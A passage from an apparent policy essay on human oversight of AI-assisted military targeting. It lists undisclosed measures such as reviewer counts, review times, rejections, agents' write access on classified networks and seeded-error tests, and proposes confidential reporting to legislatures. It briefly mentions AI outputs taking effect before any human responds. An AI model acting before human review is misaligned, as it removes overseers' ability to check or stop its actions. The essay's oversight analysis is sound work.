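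Most of the internal signs can't be judged from open sources. The Pentagon has announced how many targets it struck in Iran, but not how many people reviewed them, how long they took or how many they rejected. It hasn't published which agents have write access on classified networks or said whether any headquarters treats silence as consent. Outsiders don't know whether any staff runs seeded-error tests, and they know Israeli review times only because officers talked to a journalist.

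Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for measures that companies won't publish, perhaps as industry-wide totals. A legislature's defence committee could ask each large headquarters for similar figures: the number of items, reviewers and rejections, the median review time, the share of planted errors caught, and the share of outputs that took effect before anyone responded. There is good reason to keep these figures secret even though they would not identify any targets, because an enemy who learned that a staff misses two in three planted errors would know that decoys were worth building.
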